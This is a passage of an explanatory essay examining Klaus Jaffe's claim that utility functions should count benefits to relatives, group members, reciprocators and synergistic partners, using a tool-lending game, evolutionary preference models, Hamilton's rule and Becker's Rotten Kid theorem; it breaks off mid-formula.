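# Utility functions that count benefits to relatives, group members, reciprocators and synergistic partners

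## Payoffs, utility and the proposal to add four groups of beneficiaries

In economics, a utility function gives each outcome a number so that a person chooses the available outcome with the highest number. Economists use these functions to predict what people buy, how much they work and when they cooperate. In many models, the number depends only on what that person gets. Yet parents give up sleep for their children, neighbours lend each other tools, and some people help strangers they will never meet again. Economists and biologists have therefore looked for ways to include benefits to others in the function.

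Klaus Jaffe, a biologist at Universidad Simón Bolívar in Caracas, made one of the broadest proposals. In *Extended inclusive fitness theory* (2016), he argued that any comprehensive utility function must count benefits to relatives, group members, individuals who may return the favour, and anyone whose actions combine productively with one's own. Judging this claim requires distinguishing material payoff, utility and fitness, which are easily confused.

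### Payoff, utility and fitness

Material payoff is what a person gets from an outcome in money, goods or other resources, not counting their feelings about others. If you give a stranger your spare drill, your material payoff falls by whatever the drill was worth to you, even if you are pleased to have given it.

Utility describes a person's choices by giving each outcome a number, with u(x) greater than u(y) exactly when the person prefers x to y. When outcomes are certain, only the order of the numbers matters, so giving three outcomes the utilities 1, 2 and 3 describes the same preferences as giving them 10, 50 and 51. For a finite list of outcomes, such a function exists whenever the person can compare any two of them and the comparisons never run in a circle. When outcomes are uncertain, the person in the standard theory chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is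 the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. The gaps between the numbers then matter as well.

A person who maximises utility need not be selfish. In *Social Preferences*, a review of the experimental literature, Fehr and Charness (2024) write a self-interested person's utility function as U(own payoff) and that of a person with social preferences as U(own payoff, other's payoff), and both people maximise their utility. Utility also need not measure happiness. A father who gets up at three in the morning to feed a baby ranks getting up above staying in bed, but he may not enjoy it.

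The economist Gary Becker insisted on this reading in his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (Becker 1992). He described the economic approach as a method of analysis that assumes no particular motives. People "maximize welfare as they conceive it", and they may be selfish, altruistic or spiteful. Presenting the prize, Lindbeck (1992) suggested in *Award ceremony speech* that "theory of rational choice" would be a better name for what Becker did.

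If a definition this wide counts every choice as proof of a utility function that favours it, no choice can contradict the theory. A proposal to add terms to utility can therefore be tested only if researchers first write the function down, estimate it from one set of choices, and check whether it predicts another set.

Fitness, a quantity from biology, is expected reproductive success or, in models of culture, the rate at which others copy a trait. Jaffe uses the wide sense, in which reproduction includes the spread of any information, from genes to scientific knowledge. An organism has a fitness whether or not it wants anything, and a person who chooses not to have children can be rich and satisfied with that choice but have low fitness. The difference between fitness and utility matters here because Jaffe's case rests on the claim that natural selection gave fitness functions and utility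 functions the same form.

### The helping game

Suppose two neighbours each own a tool that the other needs this weekend. Each decides whether to lend without knowing what the other will do. Lending lowers the lender's material payoff by c = 3, through wear and lost time, and raises the borrower's by b = 10. They deal with each other once and nobody else finds out. Each cell below gives the first neighbour's material payoff, then the second's.

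| | Second neighbour helps | Second neighbour refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **First neighbour helps** | 7, 7 | −3, 10 |
| **First neighbour refuses** | 10, −3 | 0, 0 |

A neighbour who counts only his own payoff does better by refusing to lend, whatever the other neighbour does. If the other lends, he gets 7 by lending and 10 by refusing. If the other refuses, he gets −3 by lending and 0 by refusing. The difference is 3 in both cases because his own lending does not affect what he receives from the other. The other neighbour reasons in the same way, so both refuse and get 0, although each would have gained 7 if both had lent.

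Game theorists call such a resting point a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can raise his own utility by changing only his own choice. Mutual refusal is the only one here. If both neighbours help, either can gain 3 by refusing instead, and if only one helps, the helper can gain 3 by stopping.

The helping game is a prisoner's dilemma, which Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, define by the ranking of four payoffs. From highest to lowest, these are the payoffs for exploiting a cooperator, for joint cooperation, for joint refusal and for cooperating with someone who refuses. In the helping game they are 10 > 7 > 0 > −3. The game is simpler than the definition requires because its costs and benefits are additive. Two acts of help yield twice what one yields, so the game has no synergy (a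 joint result that differs from the sum of what each action yields alone).

Capraro and colleagues report that many people nevertheless cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemma experiments. Outside the laboratory, people might cooperate for a hidden return, such as a good reputation. Fehr and Charness explain that experimenters make the games anonymous and one-shot to rule this out, but add that the design may also remove parts of social life that shape how people feel about one another.

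The definition of equilibrium refers to utility, and the table shows payoffs. For a selfish player the distinction is idle. For anyone else it changes the game. The simplest way to let the other person in, which Capraro and colleagues trace to the economist John Ledyard, is a weighted sum:

utility = own payoff + α × other's payoff

The weight α is the number of units of own payoff that a person would give up for one unit to the other. A positive weight is altruism and a negative one is spite. If both neighbours have α = 0.5, the same dollars produce these utilities:

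| | Second neighbour helps | Second neighbour refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **First neighbour helps** | 10.5, 10.5 | 2, 8.5 |
| **First neighbour refuses** | 8.5, 2 | 0, 0 |

Lending now raises the lender's utility by 2 whatever the other player does, so mutual help is the only equilibrium. In general, lending changes the lender's utility by 10α − 3, so a player lends if the weight α is above 0.3 and refuses if it is below.

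Two entirely selfish neighbours would also lend their tools if a landlord imposed a fine of 4 on anyone who refused. Refusing would then yield 6 or −4 and lending would still yield 7 or −3, so both would lend. Someone who saw only the two tools change hands could not tell whether the neighbours cared about each other or feared the landlord. Explaining the lending by altruism changes the utility function, while explaining it by the fine changes the description of the situation. If the fine were removed, the selfish neighbours would stop lending and the altruistic ones would continue.

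### What Jaffe proposed

Jaffe's list of beneficiaries first appeared in a preprint, Jaffe (2015), in *Extended Inclusive Fitness Theory bridges Economics and Biology*, and the published article of 2016 repeats it. Besides direct costs and benefits, the utility function is to include benefits to kin, to group members, to individuals who might reciprocate in future, and to "any entity that might synergize the individual actions". Jaffe then condenses the list into a formula:

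u = f(i, a, e)

Here i stands for direct benefits to the person, a for benefits through assortment, and e for synergy. Assortment (Jaffe writes "assortation") is the tendency of people with the same trait to meet more often than they would by chance.

The letters come from a longer account of fitness, which Jaffe bases on an individual's capacity to survive, its success in mating, and the effects of other individuals. He divides those effects into kinship, assortment and synergy, but then treats kinship as part of assortment because a preference for cooperating with relatives is one kind of preference for similar individuals. Relatives and group members therefore share the letter a. Jaffe leaves mating success out when he moves from fitness to utility, and does not explain why.

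Jaffe lists four kinds of beneficiary but gives the function three arguments, none of them assigned to reciprocators. A reader who wants to use the function must decide which argument covers a person who may return a favour. If lending a ladder today brings the loan of a saw next month, the saw is a delayed direct benefit, which suggests i. If people who lend mostly deal with other people who lend, the benefit comes through assortment. One could also argue for e, since an exchange can leave both sides better off. An analyst who enters the saw under two letters counts it twice.

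A more serious gap is that Jaffe gives f no form and no weights. *The thermodynamic roots of synergy and its impact on society* (Jaffe, 2017) restates the theory in words without supplying either. A neighbour might directly lose 3 by lending a tool to his cousin, who gains 10. If f is a weighted sum with a weight of 0.2 on the cousin's gain, lending is worth −3 + 2 = −1 and the neighbour refuses. With a weight of 0.5, it is worth −3 + 5 = 2 and he lends. Both functions have the form u = f(i, a, e), as does one with a negative weight, under which the neighbour would accept a loss to keep the cousin from getting the tool.

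The form of the utility function matters as much as its weights. Jaffe describes fitness as a product of direct factors and factors that work through others. If utility were such a product too, a person with twice the direct benefits would give up twice as much for the same gain to a relative. If it were a weighted sum, their direct benefits would not affect how much they gave up. The formula is compatible with either form, though the two lead to different predictions about who gives.

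Jaffe's remarks on terrorism show that, in practice, the predictions come from the values assigned to the benefits. Jaffe argues that if a person attaches an infinite benefit to immortality, acts that look pathological to others are rational in terms of that person's utility function. This conclusion does follow from the infinite benefit, but a function containing only i would give the same result, because the reward in heaven goes to the attacker.

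Generality alone is not a fair objection to the proposal, because U(own payoff, other's payoff) is equally general and economists write it all the time. A general form can still make a claim about which variables matter, and Jaffe claims that a function with i alone is incomplete. But Fehr and Charness only begin with U(own payoff, other's payoff). They go on to specific versions that tests could reject, such as one in which the weight on the other's payoff depends on whether one is ahead or behind.

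It is also unclear whose benefits the letters stand for. In the list, the benefits go to other people, such as kin and group members. Directly after the formula, Jaffe rewrites it in Greek letters and explains the three arguments as benefits that the agent receives directly, through interactions with others, and through synergies that the agent's behaviour triggers. (The Greek α in that version is a benefit, not the weight α above.) The two readings give different answers in simple cases. If someone lends a tool to a brother who will never return the favour, the brother's 10 counts for something on the first reading. On the second, only what comes back to the lender counts, which is −3. The second reading hardly departs from self-interest, because a selfish person with good foresight already counts every benefit that reaches him indirectly, so only the first would require economists to change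 what people in their models want.

### Others in the utility function before Jaffe

On that first reading, the idea is old. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Edgeworth wrote that the first principle of economics is that "every agent is actuated only by self-interest", and people still quote the line as the discipline's creed. But just before it, Edgeworth acknowledged that real people may fall between the pure egoist and the pure utilitarian, so that another person's happiness "counts for a fraction" of their own.

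In a later note Edgeworth wrote the fraction into the mathematics. Each of two bargainers maximises his own utility plus λ times the other's, where λ is a "coefficient of effective sympathy". (It multiplies the other's utility, whereas α multiplies the other's material payoff.) The two can settle on any of a range of contracts where no change would suit both. Edgeworth showed that as sympathy grows, this range narrows towards the single contract with the greatest total utility. The note is a few lines long, but it already has a definite form, a weight and a consequence that one could look for, all of which Jaffe's formula lacks.

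Economics incorporated unselfish behaviour between 1961 and 1975, according to the subtitle of Fontaine's history *From Philanthropy to "Altruism"*. Becker began to model altruism within the family during that period. Models of fairness and reciprocity followed in the 1990s. Capraro and colleagues' survey places Matthew Rabin's 1993 model among those in which people answer kind acts with kind acts and unkind ones with unkind ones. In David Levine's 1998 model, the weight a person puts on someone else's payoff depends on how altruistic that other person is. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model, people dislike gaps between their own payoff and other people's, whether they have more or less. In all three models, people will give up some of their own payoff to change someone else's.

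Jaffe's 2016 article cites none of these three models, which makes economics seem less advanced than it was. Jaffe says at the outset that the paper offers only a synthesis, with no new facts and no brand new theory. The synthesis is distinctive because it tries to put relatives, group members, reciprocators and synergistic partners into a single function, and to justify including them by natural selection.

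Economists already accept that a utility function can include benefits to other people. For each of Jaffe's four groups, they would need to know whether it belongs in the function or whether a fuller description of the situation would make it unnecessary. For any group that stays, someone has to specify how its benefits enter the function and with what weight. The additions also have to correct a prediction that the simpler function would get wrong, about who cooperates, how a market behaves or what a policy achieves.

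## The argument that natural selection shaped utility functions

Jaffe's reason for putting all four groups into the utility function comes from evolution. He does not ask people what they want or estimate a function from their choices. He argues from what natural selection must have done, and the argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection shaped human behaviour.
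2. An individual's fitness depends on relatives, assortment and synergy, as well as on its own survival and mating.
3. Fitness functions and utility functions are products of the same natural forces, so they have the same form.
4. Therefore a utility function must contain terms for relatives, assortment and synergy.

Few biologists would deny that selection shaped human behaviour, but the strong version of this claim is that selection shaped the behaviour directly, and the weak version is that it shaped the capacity to learn it. Salmon fit the strong version. As the philosopher Kim Sterelny explains in *From fitness to utility*, they spawn once and die because the trip up a small clear river is so dangerous for a large fish that saving strength for a second attempt was rarely worthwhile. Sterelny suspects that they would still die after one spawning even if the rivers became safe. On the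 island of Mer, in the Torres Strait, men hunt turtles with equipment bought in shops, and the custom may be quite new. If the hunt helps them reproduce, perhaps by showing off a hunter's quality, it does so because of what they learned, and selection shaped it only indirectly, through their capacity to learn.

The premise about fitness is sound. If the payoffs in the helping game count offspring, a gene for lending to full siblings spreads under Hamilton's rule, because half of the sibling's gain of 10 is more than the lender's loss of 3. In Jaffe's simulations, synergy matters more than assortment, and assortment more than kinship, but the argument depends only on each of them mattering.

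The argument depends on the claim that fitness and utility functions have the same form. Jaffe reasons that if selection shaped organisms to maximise their capacity for adaptation, their behaviour will reflect the forces that determine fitness. The two functions would then involve the same constraints and have "equivalent structures".

### What selection favours and what people want

Biologists, following Ernst Mayr, distinguish between the ultimate and proximate causes of a behaviour. The ultimate cause is the selection that made the behaviour common, through its effect on fitness. The proximate cause is whatever produces the behaviour in the individual, such as a desire, a hormone or a habit. Vromen (2017) applies this distinction to economics in *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*.

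A desire shaped by natural selection need not be a desire for fitness itself. Fitness would be a poor guide to daily decisions because, as Price and Jones (2020) point out in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, it plays out over a longer time than the decision-maker lives. Nobody can learn by trial and error how to have great-grandchildren, so organisms rely on proximate systems that give feedback soon enough to be useful. The !Kung, foragers in southern Africa, space their births widely because a mother on the move cannot look after a second child until the first can travel unassisted. Sterelny notes that !Kung women do not plan the number of their surviving grandchildren. They may plan to have well-fed and well-behaved children, and selection can favor that goal as long as women who achieve it also tend to leave more descendants.

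Clavien and Chapuisat (2016), in *The evolution of utility functions and psychological altruism*, take up the argument that a parent who simply wanted to help a crying child would make fewer mistakes than one who had to work out each time whether helping served the parent's own interests. They extend the argument to romantic partners and long-term friends, and conclude that people came to care about partners and friends because they usually contributed to the carer's own fitness. The terms of the fitness and utility functions therefore need not match even when selection has produced both, since this gain is a direct benefit in the fitness function (Jaffe's i) but appears in the utility function as concern for somebody else.

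Suppose three men each lend a tool to a full brother. The first lends it because he gives his brother's payoff a weight of one half. The second lends to anyone he grew up with, and the third lends because he fears his mother's disapproval. Hamilton's rule favours all three loans, but only the first man has a term for relatives in his utility function. The second would also lend to an unrelated foster brother, and the third would stop lending after his mother died.

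Jaffe cites *Deep rationality*, by Douglas Kenrick and colleagues, for the idea of merging fitness and utility, but their approach does not fit well with his. According to *The nature of thinking, shallow and deep*, Kenrick and colleagues hold that selection left people with several motives, each with its own standard of success in a domain such as self-protection, and that no single proximate standard exists. One utility function could still describe how a person trades off these motives, but it would not necessarily resemble fitness.

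Jaffe's article does not discuss the distinction between ultimate and proximate causes, but he could reply that a utility function describes only choices. What the three brothers felt would not matter if all of them reliably chose as though they were maximising fitness. The question then is whether selection produces individuals who choose as if their utility functions contained Jaffe's terms, and theorists have studied that in detail.

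### Letting preferences evolve

In ordinary evolutionary game theory, individuals inherit a fixed strategy. Economists have built models in which individuals instead inherit preferences and use them to choose how to act. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, credit Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari with the most influential early version, from 1992. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, sees an advantage in modelling preferences because they guide a person even in a situation that nobody has met before, whereas a strategy only describes behaviour.

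The helping game illustrates the method, with payoffs counted in offspring. Nearly everyone in a very large population is selfish, but a small share ε has inherited a weight of α = 0.5 on the other's payoff. People meet at random and cannot see each other's preferences. Each person chooses the action with the highest utility, so the selfish refuse and the altruists lend. The modeller then adds up the material payoffs, not the utilities, because material payoffs determine the number of offspring. Everyone meets a lender with probability ε and so gains 10ε on average from others' lending. The altruists also lose 3 each time they lend, so they fall behind the selfish by 3 however many altruists there are.

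The result is the same in the reverse experiment, where a rare selfish newcomer enters a population of altruists. The altruists earn about 7 each and the newcomer earns about 10, so selfish preferences spread until everyone refuses and earns 0.

The helping game is an easy case because the best action does not depend on what the partner does. In a fishing game that Alger uses, it does. Two people fish the same lake, and a person who puts in effort x while the other puts in y receives

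(10 − y/2)x − x²

Two people who each maximise their own payoff both choose an effort of 4 and receive 16. A rare newcomer who chooses effort x nearly always meets someone fishing at 4, and so receives 8x − x², which equals 16 − (x − 4)². Any effort other than 4 therefore gives the newcomer less than 16, whatever the motive. An altruist with α = 0.5 chooses 3.5, a spiteful person with α = −0.5 chooses 4.5, and both receive 15.75.

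Alger reports a general theorem that if partners meet at random in a very large population and cannot see each other's preferences, people who maximise their own fitness resist invasion by people with any other continuous utility function. The only exceptions are preferences that could lead to the same choices. The theorem also assumes a continuous fitness function and a well-behaved set of strategies. It holds because almost every meeting is with a resident when newcomers are rare, and a fitness-maximiser by definition does as well as possible against residents.

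In the fishing game, each person's fitness depends on what the other does. If a plus replaces the minus in the formula, each person's effort makes the other's more productive, which is a form of synergy, and fitness-maximisers still prevail. The stable utility function has exactly the same form as the fitness function, as Jaffe says it should, but it puts no weight on the partner's payoff and includes synergy only through its effect on the person's own payoff. The model therefore supports Jaffe's argument only if his letters stand for benefits that come back to the agent, and it gives no reason to count the partner's gain for its own sake.

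Alger and Weibull conclude, however, that evolution favours material self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. The outcome can change if partners can see and react to each other's preferences, or if individuals tend to meet others like themselves. It can also change in small populations, where even one newcomer may alter what the residents do. Human ancestors lived in small bands, often among relatives, so the benchmark does not describe their lives. But it shows that dependence on others is not enough to make selection favour concern for them. Jaffe's premise about fitness therefore needs a further assumption about who meets whom or who can see others' preferences.

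### Inclusive fitness as a utility function

The candidate closest to Jaffe's own theory is inclusive fitness. W. D. Hamilton defined it in 1964 as an individual's reproductive success, minus whatever is due to other individuals' actions, plus the effects of the individual's own actions on others, each multiplied by relatedness. For someone who lends a tool to a full brother, this gives −3 + ½ × 10 = 2, whether or not the brother lends anything in return. Without the subtraction, the 10 that one brother gives the other would be counted twice, in full in the recipient's total and by half in the giver's.

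Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, asked whether evolved organisms behave as if this were their utility function. They used a simpler formula, own payoff plus r times the partner's payoff, which is the weighted sum from the helping game with α = r. They compared what happens in a population of hard-wired helpers and refusers with what two rational players with that utility function would do. In the population, r measures how much more likely a helper is than a refuser to have a helper as a partner.

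When costs and benefits simply add up, helping spreads if rb is greater than c, and mutual help is the only equilibrium between the rational players under the same condition. With b = 10 and c = 3, both outcomes require r to be above 0.3. Even in this case, utility functions other than inclusive fitness produce the same equilibria.

With synergy, natural selection and rational maximisation of the weighted sum can lead to different behaviour. Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by 3 and raises the partner's by 10, r is 1/4, as for half-siblings, and each party gets a bonus of 4 if both help. A rare helper has another helper as a partner about a quarter of the time and so earns −3 + ¼ × (10 + 4) = 0.5 on average, while refusers earn about 0. Helping therefore spreads until everyone does it. But if one player refuses, a rational partner who maximises the weighted sum gets −3 + ¼ × 10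 = −0.5 from helping and 0 from refusing, so he refuses too. Mutual refusal and mutual help are both equilibria for such players, and the utility function alone doesn't ensure that they reach mutual help.

A different function, proposed by Alan Grafen in 1979, does match the evolutionary outcome. A player gives weight r to the payoff he would get if his partner acted as he does, and weight 1 − r to the payoff he actually gets. Against a refuser, helping is now worth ¼ × 11 + ¾ × (−3) = 0.5, so mutual refusal is no longer an equilibrium. Okasha and Martens do not claim that this carries over to more complicated populations. The result is awkward for Jaffe because synergy, the factor he considers most important, makes the simplest way of adding relatives to utility fail. His unspecified f could accommodate Grafen's function, but his argument gives no way of finding it.

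Jaffe relies on David Queller's generalised versions of Hamilton's rule, which allow for synergy. The generalised rule that Okasha and Martens examine replaces c and b with average effects that depend on how common helpers are. In the half-sibling example, the net advantage of helping rises from 0.5 when helpers are rare to 3.5 when nearly everyone helps. An analyst cannot put these quantities into a utility function, because the organism's supposed goal would then change whenever the proportion of helpers changed.

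Biologists disagree about how generally Hamilton's rule holds, and van Veelen, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *Inclusive Fitness*, attribute the disagreement to different definitions of cost and benefit. If researchers measure costs and benefits by comparing an individual's fitness with what it would have been had the individual acted differently, the rule sometimes gets the direction of selection wrong. If they estimate them by linear regression, the rule always gets the direction right, but then no observation could count against it. A researcher with a criterion for choosing among regressions will also sometimes have to choose a non-linear one.

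Several papers defend inclusive fitness. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* (Levin and Grafen, 2019) accepts that inclusive fitness has theoretical weaknesses but argues that social biology would be more or less impossible without it. *The inclusive fitness controversy* justifies the approximation when selection acts on tiny differences between a mutant and the prevailing type. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* objects to another group's tests because they used a weighted sum, which is not what Hamilton defined. It argues that Hamilton's quantity is maximised at equilibrium once individuals can mix strategies at random. Okasha and Martens also used a weighted sum, because Hamilton's procedure requires knowing which part of a joint gain each party caused, and this is unclear with synergy.

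Biologists can appeal to tiny differences to explain how a complex instinct built up over many generations. That appeal is less useful to an economist predicting whether someone will lend a tool this weekend, because the choice is all or nothing and the bonus may be large.

### Habits, firms and changed conditions

Jaffe applies the argument to culture as well as genes. To answer the objection that economies change through culture, he combines his broad notion of reproduction with an equally broad notion of an agent, which can be an organism or a company. He grants that genes pass from parent to child while ideas also pass between unrelated people, but he considers this difference much less important than the similarities between the two processes.

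Vromen distinguishes two claims that this reply conflates. The first, an analogy, is that economic change follows the same abstract principles as biological evolution. The second, a causal claim, is that past evolution produced the preferences people have today. Either can be true without the other. Jaffe's conclusion about utility functions depends on the causal claim, but the wider definitions support only the analogy. For example, a bakery chain that opens new branches may well reproduce in Jaffe's sense, yet its growth is not evidence of whether the baker cares about his relatives.

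Cultural fitness can also differ from genetic fitness. A religious order that requires celibacy can win recruits for centuries although its members leave no children. If selection among habits shaped what people want, it favoured wants that others copy, and the "relatives" of a habit are the people who learned it from the same source. This does not imply that utility functions would count benefits to brothers and cousins. Clavien and Chapuisat doubt that cultural selection works well on preferences, because people make so many errors when they copy one another. Vromen describes the reply of Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd, who argue from their models that strong biases in learning can even speed up cultural evolution. If they are right, culture can shape wants, but not necessarily into the form that Jaffe derives from genes.

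Even wants that once served genetic fitness may no longer do so. *Applying Evolutionary Anthropology* calls it adaptive lag when the environment changes faster than an organism adapts. Sterelny gives a reason to expect a large lag in modern societies. In small traditional communities, children took most of their values from their parents and their parents' close associates, so values that reduced the number of surviving children tended to die out with the families that held them. Groups with harmful norms may also have disappeared, though how much this mattered is disputed. In a mass society, children pick up values from many unrelated people, so values that reduce the number of surviving children are less likely to die out.

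Individual experience does not correct desires the way it corrects beliefs. A person with a false belief about which mushrooms are edible soon gets an unpleasant signal, but a person who wants something useless for reproduction does not, because achieving it feels like success. Sterelny concludes that in these societies "utility is decoupled from fitness". This is a hypothesis about history rather than a measurement, and the philosopher Don Ross disputes it, arguing that fitness must count in the long run. The decoupling does not favour self-interest in particular. A concern for neighbours that increased fitness in a small band could persist in a city where it no longer does. Finding out whether it has persisted requires looking at present-day choices, since present-day fitness will not reveal it.

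### Terrorism and the problem of redescription

Jaffe offers terrorism, with its infinite benefit after death, as an example of something that the enlarged function explains and classical economics does not.

Sterelny argues that a model that relies on a norm explains something only if it comes with an independent account of where the norm came from and why it lasted. For example, many East Asian parents have preferred sons even where women were scarce. Writing a strong preference for sons into their utility functions would reproduce their behaviour but leave the preference unexplained. An infinite value on paradise, inferred from the attack it is supposed to explain, fails this standard. It also predicts too many attacks, since it should move every believer who has the means, and most believers never attack anyone.

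The infinite benefit also conflicts with Jaffe's policy advice. He recommends lowering the perceived benefits of terrorism, raising its costs and improving the alternatives. Weakening the belief in the reward could work, but raising the costs could not, because an infinite benefit exceeds any finite cost. If longer prison sentences do deter people, the benefit must be finite, and someone would have to estimate it.

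Other parts of the account are more informative. Drawing on studies of animal behaviour, Jaffe says that aggression is more likely when the odds of survival are poor, there are few other routes to success and the risk of retaliation is low. Researchers could measure these conditions before any attack and check whether they predict who joins a violent group. But explaining their effect doesn't require a term in the utility function for relatives, group members or synergistic partners, because a person who counted only his own prospects would respond to them too.

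Jaffe also compares the promise of paradise to a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated signal that triggers a stronger response than the real thing. He cites Tinbergen and Perdeck's experiments on newly hatched herring gulls, which beg for food by pecking at a parent's bill. The chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. In the wild, a chick that pecks at red near the tip of a bill gets fed, so it did not need to evolve a more exact target. The comparison may well be apt, but it counts against the claim that fitness and utility have the same form. Jaffe attributes these aims to a "simplified utility maximization function selected by evolution". A simplified function omits some of what fitness depends on, and we cannot tell from his argument whether it omits relatives, group members or partners.

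## The weight on relatives

For relatives, unlike Jaffe's other groups, biology supplies an exact number. Hamilton wrote in 1964 that selection would lead individuals to behave as if they valued each other's fitness according to how closely they were related. The weight α from the helping game then becomes relatedness:

utility = own payoff + r × relative's payoff

Helping changes the helper's utility by rb − c, so he helps when rb exceeds c.

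With b = 10 and c = 3, a full sibling's gain counts as 5, so the helper lends the tool. A half-sibling's gain counts as 2.5 and a first cousin's as 1.25, so the helper doesn't lend it to either of them. Under this rule, the highest cost a person will bear to give someone a benefit of 10 is 10 for an identical twin, 5 for a full sibling, 1.25 for a first cousin and 0 for a stranger. Unlike with u = f(i, a, e), people's choices can prove this function wrong, because a researcher knows r before anyone chooses.

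A fixed weight can fail when there is synergy, as with the half-siblings who shared a bonus. Hamilton's original derivation left synergy out (Okasha and Martens, 2016, *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*). Van Veelen (2025) derives a nested set of rules for the many other ways one individual's fitness can depend on what others do, in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*. For siblings in such games, Bergstrom (1995) derives a "semi-Kantian" utility function instead of a weighted sum, in *On the Evolution of Altruistic Ethical Rules for Siblings*.

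Hamilton's rule is also about fitness, but people give each other money, food and tools. *The amplifying role of need in giving decisions* converts these goods into fitness by multiplying r by the ratio of the relative's need to the giver's. If a dollar adds three times as much to a cousin's fitness as to the lender's, the weight on the cousin's dollars rises from 1/8 to 3/8. The cousin's gain of 10 then counts as 3.75, and the lender helps. Hamilton's rule can therefore give a poor cousin more weight than a rich brother.

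### Caring about payoffs and caring about utility

The function above counts only what a relative gets, so it doesn't describe a man who wants his sister to be happy. Suppose she gladly spends 3 to give a friend 10. A brother who puts a weight of one half on her payoff counts this as a loss of 1.5, while a brother who cares about her utility is pleased because she has done what she prefers. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, call concern for another person's outcomes "paternalistic" if it ignores that person's own preferences. They prefer models in which one person's utility contains the other's whole utility, including the other's altruism.

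Such models are circular, since her utility depends on his and his on hers. Take three siblings with material payoffs x₁, x₂ and x₃, each of whom puts a weight a on the utility of the other two:

U₁ = x₁ + a(U₂ + U₃)

and likewise for U₂ and U₃. Adding the three equations gives S = X + 2aS, where S is the sum of the utilities and X the sum of the payoffs, so S = X/(1 − 2a). Putting S − U₁ in place of U₂ + U₃ in the first equation then gives

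U₁ = [(1 − a)x₁ + a(x₂ + x₃)] / [(1 + a)(1 − 2a)]

The right-hand side no longer contains utilities. As long as a is below one half, the first sibling chooses as if placing a weight of a/(1 − a) on each of the other siblings' payoffs.

At a = 0.25, the formula becomes U₁ = 1.2x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.4x₃, and the effective weight is 1/3, which is higher than 0.25 because a gain to the second sibling also pleases the third, whose pleasure pleases the first. In the helping game, a weight of 1/3 makes the sibling's gain worth 3.33, so the tool changes hands. An analyst who mistook 0.25 for a weight on payoffs would value the gain at 2.5 and predict a refusal.

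At a = 0.5, the system has no finite solution unless the payoffs happen to sum to zero. Each unit of happiness produces half a unit in each of two siblings, so every round adds another whole unit and the total grows without limit. Above 0.5 the equations have a solution again, but it makes no sense. At a = 0.6, a gain to any sibling lowers the utility of all three. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, take a similar example from the economist David Pearce, in which two people each put a weight of 2 on the other's utility and both end up worse off when either has more of what they enjoy. Other systems have more than one solution. If two people each have a utility equal to the square root of the other's, both can be at 0 or both at 1, and the equations don't determine which.

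Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, examines when a system of this kind gives each person a unique utility function over who gets what. If all the weights are positive, it does so whenever each person's weights on the others add up to less than 1, which for the three siblings means 2a < 1. Bergstrom also extends the mathematics to an infinite line of generations who care about one another.

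Hamilton's weights apply to payoffs. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, but if three siblings each put a weight on the utilities of the other two, one half is exactly the value at which the system breaks down. To produce an effective weight of one half on payoffs, three siblings must each put 1/3 on each of the others' utilities, four siblings 1/4, and n siblings 1/n. The two kinds of weight coincide only when there are two siblings.

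Some decision theorists object to any weights on utilities. Simon and colleagues report David Bell and Ralph Keeney's argument that such weights count the same benefit twice. If a couple go out to dinner, his enjoyment raises his utility directly and again through the pleasure she takes in it. Simon and colleagues answer that one can solve for the two utilities together, as with the siblings, instead of adding an endless series. This seems right, provided that the analyst uses the solved weights to predict choices and does not add the indirect effects again.

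Ray and Vohra prove that if people affect one another only through their utilities, and the system is well behaved, no one can be made better off at an equilibrium without making someone else worse off. This holds for hatred as well as love. The result does not cover the helping game, because a borrowed tool raises the borrower's payoff directly, whether or not the lender is happy. A prisoner's dilemma fits their framework only if the utilities jump abruptly or the system stops being well behaved.

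### The altruistic head of the household

In *A Theory of Social Interactions*, Becker (1974) modelled a family with a single altruist, a household head who cares about the other members and gives them money. His Rotten Kid theorem holds that even selfish members will then do whatever maximises the whole family's income.

A father has two grown children who care only about their own spending. He weights each child's well-being half as much as his own, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person who spends twice as much. He therefore gives them money until each child spends half of what he does, which leaves him half of the family's income and each child a quarter. If he earns 160 and the children earn 20 each, the family has 200. He gives each child 30, so he spends 100 and each child spends 50.

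Now Tom can help Ann at a cost of 3 to himself and a benefit of 10 to her. If he does, he earns 17, she earns 30 and the family has 207. Their father again divides it so that each child spends a quarter, or 51.75, by giving Tom 34.75 and Ann 21.75. Tom has gained 1.75 by helping a sister to whom he is indifferent. He would still help at a cost of 9, although the limit under Hamilton's rule is 5, because any increase in the family's income benefits him.

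Tom's utility function puts no weight on his sister Ann, although an observer who saw only the two of them might conclude that it puts a large weight on her. Tom helps Ann because of gifts from his father, whose utility function does contain a kin term. The gifts affect Tom as the landlord's fine affected the selfish neighbours, and he would stop helping if his father died or ran out of money.

Bergstrom (2005), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, sets out what a proof of the theorem requires. There must be only one consumption good, and the children must care about nothing else. The amount the head of the family wants to spend on each child must rise with family income. The head must be rich enough to give something to every child whatever they do, and must divide the money after they have acted. The head does not need to watch the children. In Friedman's example in *The Economics of Altruism*,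 a boy wants to kick his sister, and the parent only needs to notice how happy each child is afterwards.

The theorem fails easily once children care about what they do as well as what they spend. Suppose that Tom can stop working, which loses him 20 in earnings and gives him leisure that he values at 8. The family as a whole would be worse off by 12. If the father looks only at spending, he divides 180 and brings Tom's spending up to 45. With the leisure, Tom has 53 instead of the 50 he had before, so he stops working. If the father also counts the leisure, he treats the family as having 188 to share and brings Tom's spending up to only 39. Tom would then end up with 47, so he keeps his job. The father therefore has to care about his children's utility, not just their material payoffs.

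Even that does not always save the theorem. Bergstrom shows that, in general, each child's utility must take the form

A(a) × own spending + B(a)

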